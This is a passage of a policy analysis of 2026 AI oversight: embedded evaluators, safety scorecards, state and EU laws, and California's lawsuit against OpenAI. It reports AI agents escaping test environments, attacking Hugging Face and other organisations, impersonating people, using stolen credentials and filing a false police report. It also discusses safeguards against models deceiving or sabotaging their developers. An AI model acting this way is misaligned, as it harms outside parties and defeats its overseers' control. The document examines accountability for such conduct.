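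In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, S.E. Gyges (2026) argues that METR's checks on Anthropic are a poor substitute for oversight because METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies provide the access and computing it needs.

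The reviews partly answer the charge that the evaluators are too friendly, since a timid evaluator probably wouldn't have reported the miscounted survey answer. The objection that they lack authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. Anthropic could end METR's access just when the findings became damaging. It would have to do so in public, which would do it some harm, though perhaps less than a damaging report would.

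### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot's access appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, called its own access "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

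OpenAI said the pilot met its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible but noted that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge. So OpenAI has probably kept its promise under the accord but not, so far, Altman's stronger pledge.

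| Evaluator | Scope | Who publishes | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | METR, with no company veto | Narrow categories of sensitive information |
| METR at OpenAI | One very large training run, within which METR sets priorities | METR | Confidential information; it can also ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four agreed questions about whether models subvert controls | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, and some of what employees say |
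| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected tests of alignment, over six weeks | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

The agreements contain some useful protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce can request more access during its pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If other evaluators published this information every year, the refusals would be one of the better measures of whether a company was becoming more guarded.

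The rule about employees is more troubling. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a month, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing that. The rule keeps Apollo from reporting gossip as a finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over how Apollo can use what employees say. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

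Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though dangerous behaviour can begin in those models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Whether this protects anyone depends on the committee, whose discussions are closed to outsiders.

Narrow access can still be useful if evaluators get it more than once. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring and had preliminarily agreed to another assessment. If METR published comparable results from both, readers could see whether OpenAI had fixed any weaknesses METR found the first time.

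### What a scorecard rewards

Information sharing accounts for ten of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index, more than any other area, and the White House study could credit companies only for what they had disclosed. A company that wants a better score can write a policy in a week, while repairing a monitoring system might take months without improving the score, because nobody outside knew the system was faulty.

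Disclosing faults can put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's August risk report revealed that a filter for chemical and biological dangers had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also highlighted the company's disclosure that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. A rival with the same faults could have said nothing and looked safer. The risk of exposing faults also discourages companies from testing their compliance programmes.

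The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to put reputational pressure on AI companies. This pressure should work particularly well on a company whose safety programme has become mainly public relations, since its managers care most about how the company looks. Whether the public gains then depends on what the graders count, because a company graded on its policies will respond by writing policies.

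Graders can make it harder for companies to earn credit just by publishing a document if they check what it contains. One indicator in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers how a developer acquired its training data. OpenAI's documents mentioned public information, material from partners and contributions from users and human trainers, but OpenAI scored zero because this description was too general. A more detailed description would have been enough, whether or not OpenAI changed how it gathered data.

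The best argument for rewarding companies for producing documents is that others can check them later. METR found the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had written its argument down. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so companies and outside investigators should publish much more of the underlying evidence. Scientists elsewhere could then reach their own conclusions and tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. METR's November assessment is much less transparent than she recommends, though not by METR's choice.

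That defence applies only to statements that someone could show to be false. An evaluator with access to the logs can check a company's statement that no agent ran unmonitored in July, but not its promise to take monitoring seriously. A scorecard that gave credit only for checkable statements, and more credit once an outsider had tested them, would still reward paperwork, but a company could improve its grade only by making claims that someone could prove wrong.

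## Laws and lawsuits that turn safety promises into duties

Unlike an invited evaluator, a state attorney general can subpoena an AI company's files, and a judge can order the company to change what it does. In 2026 governments began to use these powers on AI developers, partly under new AI safety laws and partly under much older laws against misleading or endangering the public.

### What the new laws require

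The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first American law of this kind, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks they have assessed from models they use internally.

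SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests. The company describes them in its framework, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine is therefore in breach, even though it has tested far more than a company that complies by running the three it promised.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than that bill and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and that legislators had traded away liability provisions.

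Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. That version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment defines large developers by their revenue instead of their computing power. The final Act has lower fines than the original proposal and no rules on outside audits or whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has since enacted a law on the same subjects, and the American Enterprise Institute's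 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on testing. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, including with hostile prompts, and must also reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where doing so would help to reduce risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show by other means that it obeys the Act.

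| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Required tests | Those in the company's own framework | Those in the company's own framework | Model evaluations and adversarial tests |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
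| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. Its largest possible European fine would be $900 million. If fines alone determined how companies behaved, they would give much more attention to European law than to California's.

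### The Commission's first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order changes and fine companies. As a last resort it can take a model off the European market. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks their agents had carried out during tests that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's attacked three organisations.

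*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, and the attacks happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the attacks as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disputed this reading of the Act.

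If those lawyers are right, the Act could cause some drift. A company that let the law set its priorities would assign its safety staff to the report due before release and give less attention to the test environment, where the damage happened. A precise law that covers the wrong stage of the work can have the same effect as the vague laws Edelman worried about.

### California's suit against OpenAI

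On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Eight other states had sued the company in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users, but California's suit is about the company's safety programme.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models and tested them in an environment with known flaws, while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled. For weeks, OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

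The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. This may be because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident mainly when someone is killed or physically injured, and nobody was. The older laws also let a court order the company to change its practices.

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) sets out Bonta's legal claims. The first is deception, both in what OpenAI told the public about safety and in what its agents did when they impersonated people and used stolen credentials. If the court accepts the second part, OpenAI could be liable for lies that none of its employees told. Bonta also claims that it was unfair to build such capable models without safeguards to match the risk, and that the attacks are a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the whole community shares. States have used nuisance law against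 polluters and opioid makers.

Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each one. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the penalty would apply separately to both defendants, the company and the foundation behind it. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation per misled customer, and there were a million such customers, the total would be $5 billion.

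OpenAI had told the public about only 27 such incidents. It may have hidden the others, or it may have used a narrower definition in public than with investigators. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Vinyas thinks that if the company did obstruct the investigation, its public statements about transparency are hard to take as sincere.

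OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that don't act as the company intends (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

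Pusateri has a point about the other laboratories. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same competition law that month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police. But escapes by rivals' agents would not be a defence for OpenAI if it misled the public about its own tests.

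A week after filing the suit, Bonta told readers of his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

### One promise, from pledge to evidence

OpenAI's promise to test its models before release has gone through most of these stages. OpenAI made the promise to the White House in 2023 as a voluntary commitment, then set out the details in its Preparedness Framework. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the company to publish a framework and follow it.

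The first public dispute came within six weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving or sabotaging the company. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act alone for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous.

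Under the voluntary system, this would have been an argument between a company and its critics about what a sentence meant. Under SB 53, the attorney general could take it to court, and would need the framework as it stood on launch day, the report published with the model, and internal records of which safeguards were running. The law requires companies to publish the first two, and the attorney general can subpoena the internal records.

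California's suit uses OpenAI's assurances differently. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta needs to show only that they were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI broke a rule in its framework or meant to mislead anyone. A company therefore can't escape this law by moving a promise from its legal document to its voluntary one if it keeps making the promise in public.

The suit also shows that a promise to test models before release doesn't cover harm done during testing. OpenAI was testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face, so it could have fully kept its 2023 promise and still caused the damage.

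### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and the shares were trading by the end of November. A listed company's statements about safety are also statements to investors, who can sue if a false one costs them money. If the false statement is in the documents for the original share sale, investors don't have to prove that the company knew it was false. For later statements, they have to show that the company knew or was reckless.

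Courts treat vague statements differently from exact ones. When investors sued Hewlett-Packard because its chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, a federal appeals court ruled that the code could not have misled them because such codes describe aspirations. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors in the coal company Massey Energy sued over its published accident rates, which they said were false, and got a $265 million settlement. A listed company therefore takes little legal risk by saying "We are committed to safety", but it could have to pay investors if it says "no agent ran unmonitored in July" and that turns out to be false.

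Half-truths are also risky. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over them under the main anti-fraud rule, but not over pure silence. Suppose a future Anthropic report again described a research speed-up just below twofold as "not yet by a factor of 2". If the true figure mattered to investors, they could argue that the wording misled them. To avoid that risk, Anthropic's lawyers could ask for the report to give the exact figure or to leave out the sentence.

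Securities law protects people who buy shares, so the victims of an accident get nothing from it unless they are also shareholders. It also punishes misleading statements rather than harm. A company that clearly warns investors that its agents may break into other people's computers has a good defence to a securities claim if they do. A stock market listing should therefore make companies franker about the dangers they must disclose, but it gives them much less reason to remove those dangers.

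### Test more, promise less, write less down

These rules give a company some reason to test more. A company whose model attacks strangers can now face a lawsuit and an investigation in Europe, so it has more to gain from finding the fault first. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had better security, and said that its new precautions had caused "great cost and delays" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But OpenAI took these steps under heavy criticism and before California sued, so the law may have had little to do with them.

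The second incentive is to promise less. SB 53's fines are too small to explain much of it. A company with a 20% chance of missing one of its own deadlines would face an expected fine of $200,000 (20% × $1 million), which is less than many AI engineers earn in a year. The larger risk is that an official finding of a broken promise would help anyone else who wanted to sue. Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy in the month before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI did the same in May. The timing fits this incentive, though a company might also separate them to make its legal duties easier to follow.

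SB 53 allows a company to weaken its safety promises but makes this harder in one respect. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The third incentive is to write less down. This is the compliance trap again, and Bonta's claim that OpenAI broke its internal policies strengthens the incentive, because a company can't break a policy it doesn't have. SB 53 counters this incentive by requiring a company that redacts a published document to explain why and keep the full version for five years, but no rule can preserve a memo that an engineer decided not to write. There is no direct evidence yet that AI companies are recording less, and it would be very hard to find because it would consist of missing documents.

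### Do legal duties hollow out a programme or strengthen it?

Edelman's theory predicts that companies will shape the meaning of a vague law. In civil rights law, employers' own structures took decades to become a standard of compliance. AI developers began to publish safety frameworks in 2023, two years before California made such frameworks the centre of a new law, SB 53. According to the Governor of California's summary (2025), a company must describe how it has incorporated national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the industry agrees on weak practices, a company can comply by describing them accurately.

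While legislators were considering the bill, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies duplicate work, but it would also have judged their compliance by what they had signed rather than what they did. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked for stricter rules, including a duty to monitor models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra "teams, technology, internal policies, committees" could make it harder for smaller rivals to compete, but that the protections may also be necessary.

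One argument for SB 53 is that it gives safety staff some of the authority that company lawyers already have, because a manager who wants to skip a test in the published framework is now asking the company to break the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also protects whistleblowers. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report a danger, update them monthly on the report, and bring such reports to officers and directors every quarter. Safety employees often struggle to get a warning to somebody with the power to stop a launch, and the quarterly requirement ensures that their reports reach the company's leaders.

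That authority covers only what the framework contains. It doesn't help a researcher who wants a test the company never promised, and such a test may be harder to get if the company's lawyers have become wary of new promises.

The older evidence suggests that outside pressure works better when officials check results than when they check whether a company has a policy. By that standard, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weaker than the European Act, and California's suit may matter more than any of them, because Bonta is asking whether OpenAI's test environment contained its agents. Pusateri replied by listing three steps, two of which were documents and one a change to the safeguards. OpenAI may well cite all three in court, as employers once cited their grievance procedures. The judge could accept the reports and the framework as proof of care, or could consider how many agents have escaped since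 OpenAI wrote them.
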